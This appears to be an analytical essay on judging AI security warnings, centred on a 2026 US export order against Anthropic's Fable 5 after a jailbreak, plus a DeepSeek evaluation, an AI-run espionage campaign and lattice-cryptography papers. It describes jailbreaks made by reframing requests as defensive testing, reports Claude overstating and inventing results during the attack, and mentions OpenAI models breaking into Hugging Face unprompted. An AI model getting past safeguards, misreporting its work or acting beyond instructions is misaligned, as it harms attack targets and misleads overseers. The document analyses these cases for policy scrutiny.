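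Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5, which went to vetted organisations, had fewer safeguards. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

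The next table combines the accounts in Nolan, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

| Eastern time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | On a call about another subject, Amazon's Andy Jassy mentions that his researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials send him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
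| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call officials | Unnamed sources |
| Early Friday, June 12 | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order | Anthropic, on the record |
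| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | News reports, and Anthropic's statement that it was removing access |

If the 90-minute limit was real, it ran out at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the order arrived. The two sides disagree about the morning, and phone records would show who is right. The official describes hours of persuasion, but a person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the demand came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat.

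Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* includes conflicting accounts of whether anyone could reach Dario Amodei. An unnamed official says the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat. An unnamed person close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The order is better documented because reporters saw it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check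 its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

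### The administration's reasons

David Sacks gave the administration's fullest public defence the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that he accused the company of inconsistency for calling a way around its safeguards minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

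Unnamed officials gave Fox Business another reason. They said they had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order, and they thought the company had dismissed them. This complaint is about Anthropic's attitude and could be justified even if the jailbreak was trivial.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, testified to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

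The best argument for the order is that people might soon have unlocked the model's more dangerous abilities. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials this would happen. On this view, the demonstration could be harmless in itself and still show that the barrier to those abilities was weak.

That inference needs more evidence than a single jailbreak. Many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken. If 95% of well-protected models and nearly all poorly protected ones can be jailbroken in some narrow way, finding one such jailbreak has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 and should hardly change anyone's opinion of the safeguards. The amount of work the jailbreak took and how much it unlocked would be far more informative.

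### What the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic said on June 12 that it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if everyone had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

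Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers got around a refusal by reframing the request as ordinary defensive work, then needed several manual steps to produce scripts for testing the fixes. She does not consider this a bypass. She thinks defenders need this help and that removing it would make the model worse at fixing software.

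Moussouris has relevant experience and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. Their support is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Moussouris wrote that colleagues who shared her view had not read the research.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a detail missing from the company's first statement, that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, a foreign spy would not have needed Fable 5 for anything described in Amazon's report.

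Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account, but inventing it would have been risky, since CAISI is part of the department that had just shut down Anthropic's product. The account also seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI thought well of the original safeguards, either its assessment before the order was different or the order was based on something else.

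### Competing explanations

The jailbreak may have been only the last of several causes. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*: the jailbreak, Anthropic's sharing of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company, and Anthropic's older quarrel with the Pentagon. He thinks the public may never learn which was decisive.

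The evidence for the second cause comes mostly from unnamed sources. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the government had approved 111 new organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including the South Korean company. Some reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied having links with China. A person close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off the company's access when asked.

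The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* takes this to mean that Amazon's call was only the final trigger, and notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. This account suits Bezos because it makes Amazon's call less important, but a draft of Lutnick's letter dated before June 11 would confirm it.

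The way the government lifted the controls also suggests that officials cared about who had Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of American organisations. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. If the jailbreak of Fable 5 had been the only worry, officials would have had little reason to be so cautious about those partners.

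The Pentagon quarrel is a weaker explanation. Sacks denied any connection, and none of the published terms concerned military use of Claude, though we would expect the government to demand such terms if it were settling that dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether he was watching a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

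Amazon had mixed interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, but, as the newsletter *Investor and Informant* points out, it also sells access to rival models. Two unnamed people told Fortune that Jassy stressed his concern about every company's most advanced models. An investor who wanted to hurt a competitor would have cheaper ways to do it. Amazon may simply have reported a finding without expecting such a drastic response.

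### How many marks of pressure were present?

The 90-minute deadline would be the clearest sign of pressure, but the claim comes from unnamed people on Anthropic's side. Even if they are right, acting quickly was defensible because the model had been public for three days, and a criminal with a serious jailbreak would not have waited for a meeting before using it.

The evidence that the government withheld information is mixed. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. But according to Nolan, Amazon had already told Anthropic what its researchers had found, so Anthropic knew about the technique. The public had less information. The government has released neither Amazon's report nor its own assessment, although by July Anthropic had blocked the technique and a summary would have carried little risk.

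The size of the demand is much harder to explain innocently. A narrow jailbreak that reproduced what weaker models could do led to the loss of a product that Anthropic said reached hundreds of millions of people. This is partly because the Commerce Department regulates exports and has no power to order a software fix. Even its export powers may not have applied. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because customers use the models over the internet and never receive a copy.

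The government also acted only against Anthropic. An unnamed official responded that no other model on the market matched Mythos. That is a fair reason to treat Mythos differently if the danger comes from its full abilities, but Amazon's researchers had not reached those abilities. The government could defend either a strict rule for the strongest models or a rule against this kind of jailbreak, but the second rule would have required it to act against OpenAI too.

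The administration gained more influence over AI companies than its executive order had given it. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments. After June 12 no company could dismiss that threat as a bluff, though Schelling might have objected that it did not commit the government to act.

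On this record, the order can therefore be called pressure, in the sense that officials threatened a company to make it change its behaviour. The evidence does not show that they invented the danger. They may have been sincerely alarmed by a report that they overestimated. Because CAISI's assessment is secret, it is impossible to tell how carefully anyone checked the report.

### After the order

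Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Moussouris was wrong that nothing could be done about the behaviour, but she correctly predicted that any fix would hinder defenders.

OpenAI adjusted too, limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's path, a threat that makes the nominally voluntary system largely compulsory in practice.

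This kind of pressure can also lead to fewer warnings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the order would discourage developers from being open with the government. A company that expects a minor finding to take its product off the market has a reason to test less or to keep its partners from testing.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic has proposed a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would be scored on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would make it easier to spot demands that are out of proportion to the risk. But the companies writing this one sell AI, and Amazon's June finding would score very low on the first criterion. A low score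 could reassure people outside those companies only if the government also had a say in the scale.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

When a government warns about AI from a rival country, it may be trying to protect users, help its own companies, or both. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

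The American models did better than DeepSeek's on nearly all the tests. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives the main security results. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

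The first of these results is the most useful because it gives both rates, whereas "four times as often" could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. The figure for DeepSeek's growing popularity has a similar problem. Downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, but DeepSeek first became famous that month.

Officials described the findings in stronger terms than the tests could support. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reports that the evaluation called Chinese models "adversary AI". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes Lutnick, whose department promotes American exports as well as testing foreign models, as saying that relying on them was "dangerous and shortsighted". A model's poor resistance to jailbreaks is a good reason not to use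 it for a bank's customer service, but it is not evidence that the model serves a hostile state's interests. The software developer Eric Hartford made this objection at the time, calling the evaluation a political attack and noting that it had shown no back doors, spyware or data theft.

The choice of target was political too, since President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models. Politics could have biased which tests CAISI ran and which results it put first. It is less likely to explain the gap between 94% and 8%, because anyone, including DeepSeek, could download the model, repeat the test and embarrass the agency. This warning showed fewer signs of pressure than the Fable 5 order because it set no deadline, included figures, and was a request to choose another product.

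### Accusations of copying

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models' output to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that this strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, or less than 1%. Anthropic's account records are probably good evidence that somebody collected the answers, though outsiders cannot inspect them. They are weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

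The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar charge against Chinese entities in April, and Chinese officials rejected it. DeepSeek had already answered an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that web pages in their training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. That could explain why a model sometimes sounds like a competitor, but not why there were thousands of fake accounts. Critics of Anthropic replied that it had itself trained on pirated books, which may make the company hypocritical but has no bearing on what its rivals did.

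Some versions of the accusation go well beyond the evidence. *Investor and Informant* states, without proof, that Claude's answers made up a substantial part of the training data for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and that the June export order cut off this supply. If Chinese progress depends mainly on copying, Chinese models should fall further behind whenever American companies succeed in blocking access. Researchers could check this after each major crackdown.

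### Charges that a warning helps the enemy

President Trump has called talk of AI danger a "hoax" that helps China. This claims both that the danger is false and that China gains when Americans believe in it. The second claim could be true even if the danger is real, because a country can fall behind a rival by taking a justified precaution.

Events in June partly supported the second claim. Within a day of the Fable 5 shutdown, Zhipu released a new open-weight model and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American AI. Its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to *Investor and Informant*. But Zhipu gained from an order by Trump's own government, not from researchers' warnings.

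The administration's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the first claim. Trump had delayed an earlier version of his AI order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, and a few weeks later his commerce secretary treated an American model as a possible weapon for foreign spies. The two positions are consistent only if "hoax" excludes warnings about hacking and refers to warnings about extinction or loss of control. Supporting the charge would require evidence that the people giving those warnings do not believe them, or that the danger they describe does not exist.

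Chinese authorities issue warnings about foreign technology that raise the same questions of motive. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, over alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain if customers stopped buying from Nvidia. The regulator had some reason to ask, because American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips.

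A Chinese warning of February 2026 looks more like ordinary security advice. The industry ministry said that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent created by an Austrian programmer, could expose users to attack if they set it up badly. It advised them to check whether the agent was open to the internet and to control who could use it. Chinese cloud companies were making money by hosting OpenClaw, so the advice did not obviously favour domestic business. Users could also follow it without deciding whether to trust the ministry.

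### How the missile gap was exposed

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. The best-known case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

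Analysts had few direct observations, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that the factories would build that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about production. Then American satellites began photographing the places where the missiles would have to be. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25.

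The disagreement between agencies was a clue even before the photographs arrived. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds. This does not prove that the Air Force was lying, since officers who spend their careers preparing for a threat may sincerely overestimate it.

A downloadable model such as DeepSeek's allows the same kind of direct count, because independent researchers can run it and measure how often it fails. They could not test Fable 5 this way while officials and Anthropic argued about how dangerous it was, because the order had taken the model offline for everyone.

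## How to judge whether a warning matches its evidence

Anyone with enough computing power can check the American findings about DeepSeek by downloading the model. Most warnings come with far less to check, sometimes only a company report or a few sentences from an official. People who cannot repeat the test can still judge how well whoever issued the warning has supported the claim.

### Eight criteria

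A sender with good evidence can usually meet most of these criteria, and a sender without it will find them hard to fake.

- The claim is specific enough to be wrong. If no result could contradict a warning, no result can support it either. "AI is changing cybercrime" will survive anything that happens, but "this model can complete this 32-step attack without help" might not survive the next test.
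- The sender compares the danger with earlier models or existing tools. A model that finds a software flaw adds little danger if free software finds it too.
- The sender discloses methods and uncertainty. Three successes in 10 attempts and 300 in 1,000 are both 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% in the first case and only from 27% to 33% in the second.
- Someone who does not gain from the warning has checked it. Reviewers whom the sender picks may be honest, but the sender can pick the ones most likely to agree.
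- The sender argues for the step from test to real harm. A simulated network without defenders differs from a bank, and the sender should explain why the result would carry over.
- The requested action is in proportion to the finding. A demand much larger than the finding is also one of the marks of pressure.
- The sender treats its own systems and its rivals' alike. A reader can swap the names and ask whether the sender would still call the same flaw serious.
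- The sender corrects the claim publicly if it fails. Everyone makes mistakes, and a sender who admits them gives readers more reason to trust the claims it has left standing.

Adding these criteria up into a score would be a mistake, because a warning could meet seven of them and still give nobody a reason to act if the one it misses is showing how the evidence leads to real harm.

### Standards from intelligence, medicine and AI testing

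ICD 203, the American intelligence directive with the official probability scale, also requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including how a source got the information, what might bias it, how old the information is and whether an adversary could have planted it. Analysts must separate what sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. They must also consider other explanations, especially when the evidence is uncertain or a mistake would have serious consequences. The rules suit secret evidence because an analyst can describe a source without naming it.

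The directive's standards suit AI companies less well than intelligence analysts, because the companies sell what they are assessing. Many readers of intelligence reports also have security clearances and can ask to see more. A company could follow the directive fully in a public report, and its readers would still have no way to question the source.

Medical researchers began developing the GRADE system in 2000 to rate the evidence behind treatment recommendations. It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies were badly run, if their results disagree, if they tested different people or treatments from the ones in question, if there is too little data, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very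 large.

The 2026 laboratory trial, in which 153 novices worked with or without AI, shows how this would work. The trial was randomised, so its evidence starts at high certainty. A reviewer would probably take off one level for too little data, since only nine people completed the core tasks, and another because the trial used mid-2025 models and harmless stand-ins for a weapon. The trial is therefore low-certainty evidence about whether today's models help novices make weapons, although it was unusually careful.

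Guideline writers using GRADE also rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient could otherwise die. Someone warning about AI can likewise admit that the evidence is weak and still urge people to install an update that takes an hour.

GRADE is poorly suited to single demonstrations, which are a common kind of AI evidence. It gives a single case very little weight because one patient's recovery may be luck. But if an AI model breaks into a computer system once without help, that proves it can. Researchers also rarely have time to run several trials of a model before its successor replaces it.

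STREAM is the most relevant of the three. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts and published it in August 2025 as a standard for reporting AI evaluations, beginning with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under the standard, developers should state which threat a test represents, show a sample question, specify the model version and its safeguards, report how much the scores vary and how they compare with human performance, and explain how the results led to their conclusion.

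A developer can comply with all of this and still have run a poor test, because STREAM covers only how the test is reported, and readers still have to judge the test itself. STREAM is also of little use when a warning rests on an incident or a mathematical proof, as the next two warnings do.

### The espionage report of November 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with little human involvement. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude it was doing legitimate tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four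 to six decision points in each campaign.

The figures are specific, but the percentage could mean several things. Suppose attackers spend 40 hours building a system and 5 hours supervising it, while the model runs for 15 hours and issues 900 of the 1,000 commands. The model has done 90% of the work if we count commands and 25% if we count hours.

Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file signatures and other traces that defenders look for in their own records. Without them, a company could not use the report to check whether the same group had attacked it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said their absence suggested that Anthropic did not want to be challenged on the details. He also thought that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the attackers had used. Dan Tentler,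 founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so the people who most needed the indicators may have received them. Publishing them could also have shown the attackers what investigators knew. But other technology companies often publish indicators when they report on state hackers, and Anthropic could have released a few old ones at little risk.

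The lack of an outside review of Anthropic's logs is a more serious weakness than the missing indicators. Indicators such as internet addresses can help to show who attacked, but not whether a person or a model typed the commands, which is the main question. A reviewer who had read the logs could have answered it and confirmed or corrected the 80 to 90% figure.

The attribution to China is even weaker. Anthropic stated it with "high confidence" but did not publish its reasons or say which other explanations it had ruled out, such as criminals or contractors working for themselves. ICD 203 would require both. China's government routinely denies sponsoring such attacks.

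Anthropic was more candid about the model in the report, writing that Claude had often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. This made the attack sound less impressive, which we would not expect from pure advertising. Within a day, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

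Anthropic advised security teams to try using AI for defence, which is easy to follow but also benefits Anthropic because it sells AI. It added that other companies' models could probably be misused in the same way, though it could not see how people used them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which makes the main claim easier to believe but does not show what happened in 2025.

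### The lattice papers

Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Large quantum computers, which do not exist yet, could solve the ones behind today's most common systems. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, therefore published replacements called post-quantum standards. The two most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

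On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four lattice papers by an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. The other papers support the security of unstructured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but were "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices.

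Both statements can be true because the advantage of the new attack is asymptotic, meaning that it appears only as the problem gets very large. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time. If n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts stays fixed, the number of steps grows roughly like:

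n^(c × log n)

Here c is a constant. This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^(n/2), but a large c can make it much larger when n is small. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(15 × log₂ n). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^960, so nobody would use the new one. At n = 8,192, the old attack takes 2^4,096 steps and the new one takes 2^2,535, so the new one is far faster. The new attack becomes the faster one a little above n = 4,096.

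ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. Their stronger versions add more parts of that size, so even the strongest are no closer to the sizes at which the new attack would win. The review group calculated that 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard this way.

Anthropic's model wrote proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, including the trivial ones that human authors skip. This rules out the mistake that ended an earlier scare. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that could have undermined lattice encryption, and experts took eight days to find an error in it, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

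The proof checker Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem matters in practice. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to Anthropic's notes on where the checked version departs from the papers, and adds that a proof in Lean may not cover every published claim. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) argues more broadly that a verified proof does not by itself establish what the result means for security. People still had to compare the attack with real systems to judge its practical effect.

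Twenty-one cryptographers did so. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on November 16, two weeks before publication. They found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks on the standards, which are already impractical. They also thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and said the key question was whether these would reduce the computation needed to break the real standards.

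The panel was not fully independent, since a member works at IBM, which helped develop the standards' algorithms (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). NIST (2026), which chose the standards and would be embarrassed if they failed, said on December 3 that it had assessed the research and remained confident in them. Both judgements deserve more trust than these ties suggest, because the papers and proofs are public and any rival cryptographer could build a reputation by showing that the panel was wrong.

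The security engineer Keegan Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Nobody can run the attack and time it, so the estimate of the computing effort it requires depends on calculation. The panel disclosed that it used AI models to help with that calculation.

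The reviewers recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys could cause a mistake that exposes data. This limited response is in proportion to the immediate danger, which is small.

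### A frightening week before a calm paper

Although the publication was careful, less careful public comments had fed rumours in the days before it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes how the rumours grew. On Friday, November 27, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming, though he said it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the review group's new website. People took this as a hint that someone had broken encryption, and Weis had to explain that the group was independent and he was not announcing anything.

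Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners on Monday. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me". His complaint is fair, because Anthropic had known for at least two weeks that it would need to calm people, and it could have stated in one sentence that no system in use was at risk without revealing anything to attackers.

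Others understated the research's importance. Mert Mumtaz, whose company Helius provides infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Solana, dismissed it as a "nothingburger" before he could have read it, and again afterwards. He was right that it broke nothing, but the panel considered it serious enough to ask NIST for standards based on other kinds of mathematics.

The criteria apply to what a sender publishes, so they would not cover this episode. Anthropic's papers matched their evidence, but for several days many people believed something much worse than the papers supported.

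### A discovery that officials would not describe

On December 2, two days after the papers appeared, the NSA and two other federal agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" affecting "some" of the encryption now in use. At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. According to the Hindustan Times article *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery and declined to name the companies.

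Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), added the next day that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use today, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

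The British confirmation adds less than it seems to. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner, through classified channels. The judgement that it was "valid" is a second opinion only if British experts tested the discovery themselves, and he did not say whether they had done so or had accepted the American assessment.

The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, some of which protect ordinary websites. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not call these methods broken or weakened, and that none of them is currently approved for US national security systems. The instruction to remove them therefore does not show that the companies had broken them. The NSA even suggested 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of one established method, as a stopgap, which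 it would be unlikely to do if it thought AI had already broken RSA at that size.

The table applies the criteria to all three warnings.

| Criterion | Espionage report, November 2025 | Lattice papers, November 30, 2026 | Official warnings, December 2–3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | Partly: it gives numbers, but "80 to 90%" of the work has no clear meaning | Yes: a theorem with a stated running time | No: "some" systems and "recent discoveries" |
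| Comparison | With Anthropic's own earlier cases, but hardly with existing hacking software | Yes, with the best known attacks | Only that the discovery is unlike the lattice result |
| Methods and uncertainty | Stages of the attack, but no logs and no basis for blaming China | Public papers and proofs, with the limits stated | None |
| Disinterested checking | None published | Strong, though some reviewers have ties to the standards | Officials and the companies; no outside reviewer named |
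| Step to real harm | A real incident, with the damage unstated | Anthropic and the panel both say there is no practical attack | Stated without an explanation |
| Proportionate request | Yes, though Anthropic sells what it recommends | Yes | Mostly: faster progress on upgrades already under way |
| Equal treatment | Assumes that rivals' models share the problem | Reports results for and against lattices | Impossible to judge |
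| Public correction | Yes, within a day | None needed so far | No date for saying more |

The lattice papers are by far the best documented, but they describe the least urgent of the three dangers. The official warnings are the worst documented and may describe the most urgent one. If they do, ranking the dangers by how well they are documented would reverse their order of urgency.

### What secrecy does and does not show

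Secrecy is usually weak evidence that an official is bluffing. A bluffing official has no evidence to publish, but an official with a real discovery would usually keep it secret too. If someone receiving a warning thinks there is an 80% chance that the claimed weakness is real, and officials would conceal 95% of real weaknesses of this kind, then learning that they have concealed this one should lower the 80% only to 79%. If officials normally published half of such discoveries, the same secrecy would lower it to 67%. Secrecy is therefore most suspicious when publication would be harmless, as with the June jailbreak of Fable 5 after Anthropic had blocked it.

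The NSA has kept one secret for an honest reason and another for an apparently dishonest one. In the honest case, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement, and neither would explain how they had chosen one of its central components. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack, which the standard resisted unusually well. In 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed that the designers had already known about the method. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept it secret because it would have worked against many other systems.

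The second secret concerned Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST adopted in 2006. Researchers showed the next year that whoever designed it could have kept a key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had kept such a key. The NSA's silence looked the same to outsiders in both cases, and they learned more from independent cryptographers than from anything the agency said.

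This history is relevant to the December warning, because an agency that also breaks codes might steer people towards encryption it can read. But the NSA was recommending public standards, which cryptographers around the world had examined for years. Better encryption would also make the NSA's spying harder, and a warning is more believable when it goes against the sender's interests.

### What an official can reveal

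Officials can say a good deal about secret evidence without exposing it:

- How confident they are, and why. Whitehouse's "valid" is clear about whether the discovery is real, but not about how bad it is.
- What kind of source they have. A mathematical proof, a working attack and an agent's report deserve different amounts of trust. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials presented claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories as solid intelligence, and the public did not know that they depended heavily on one defector, who later admitted lying.
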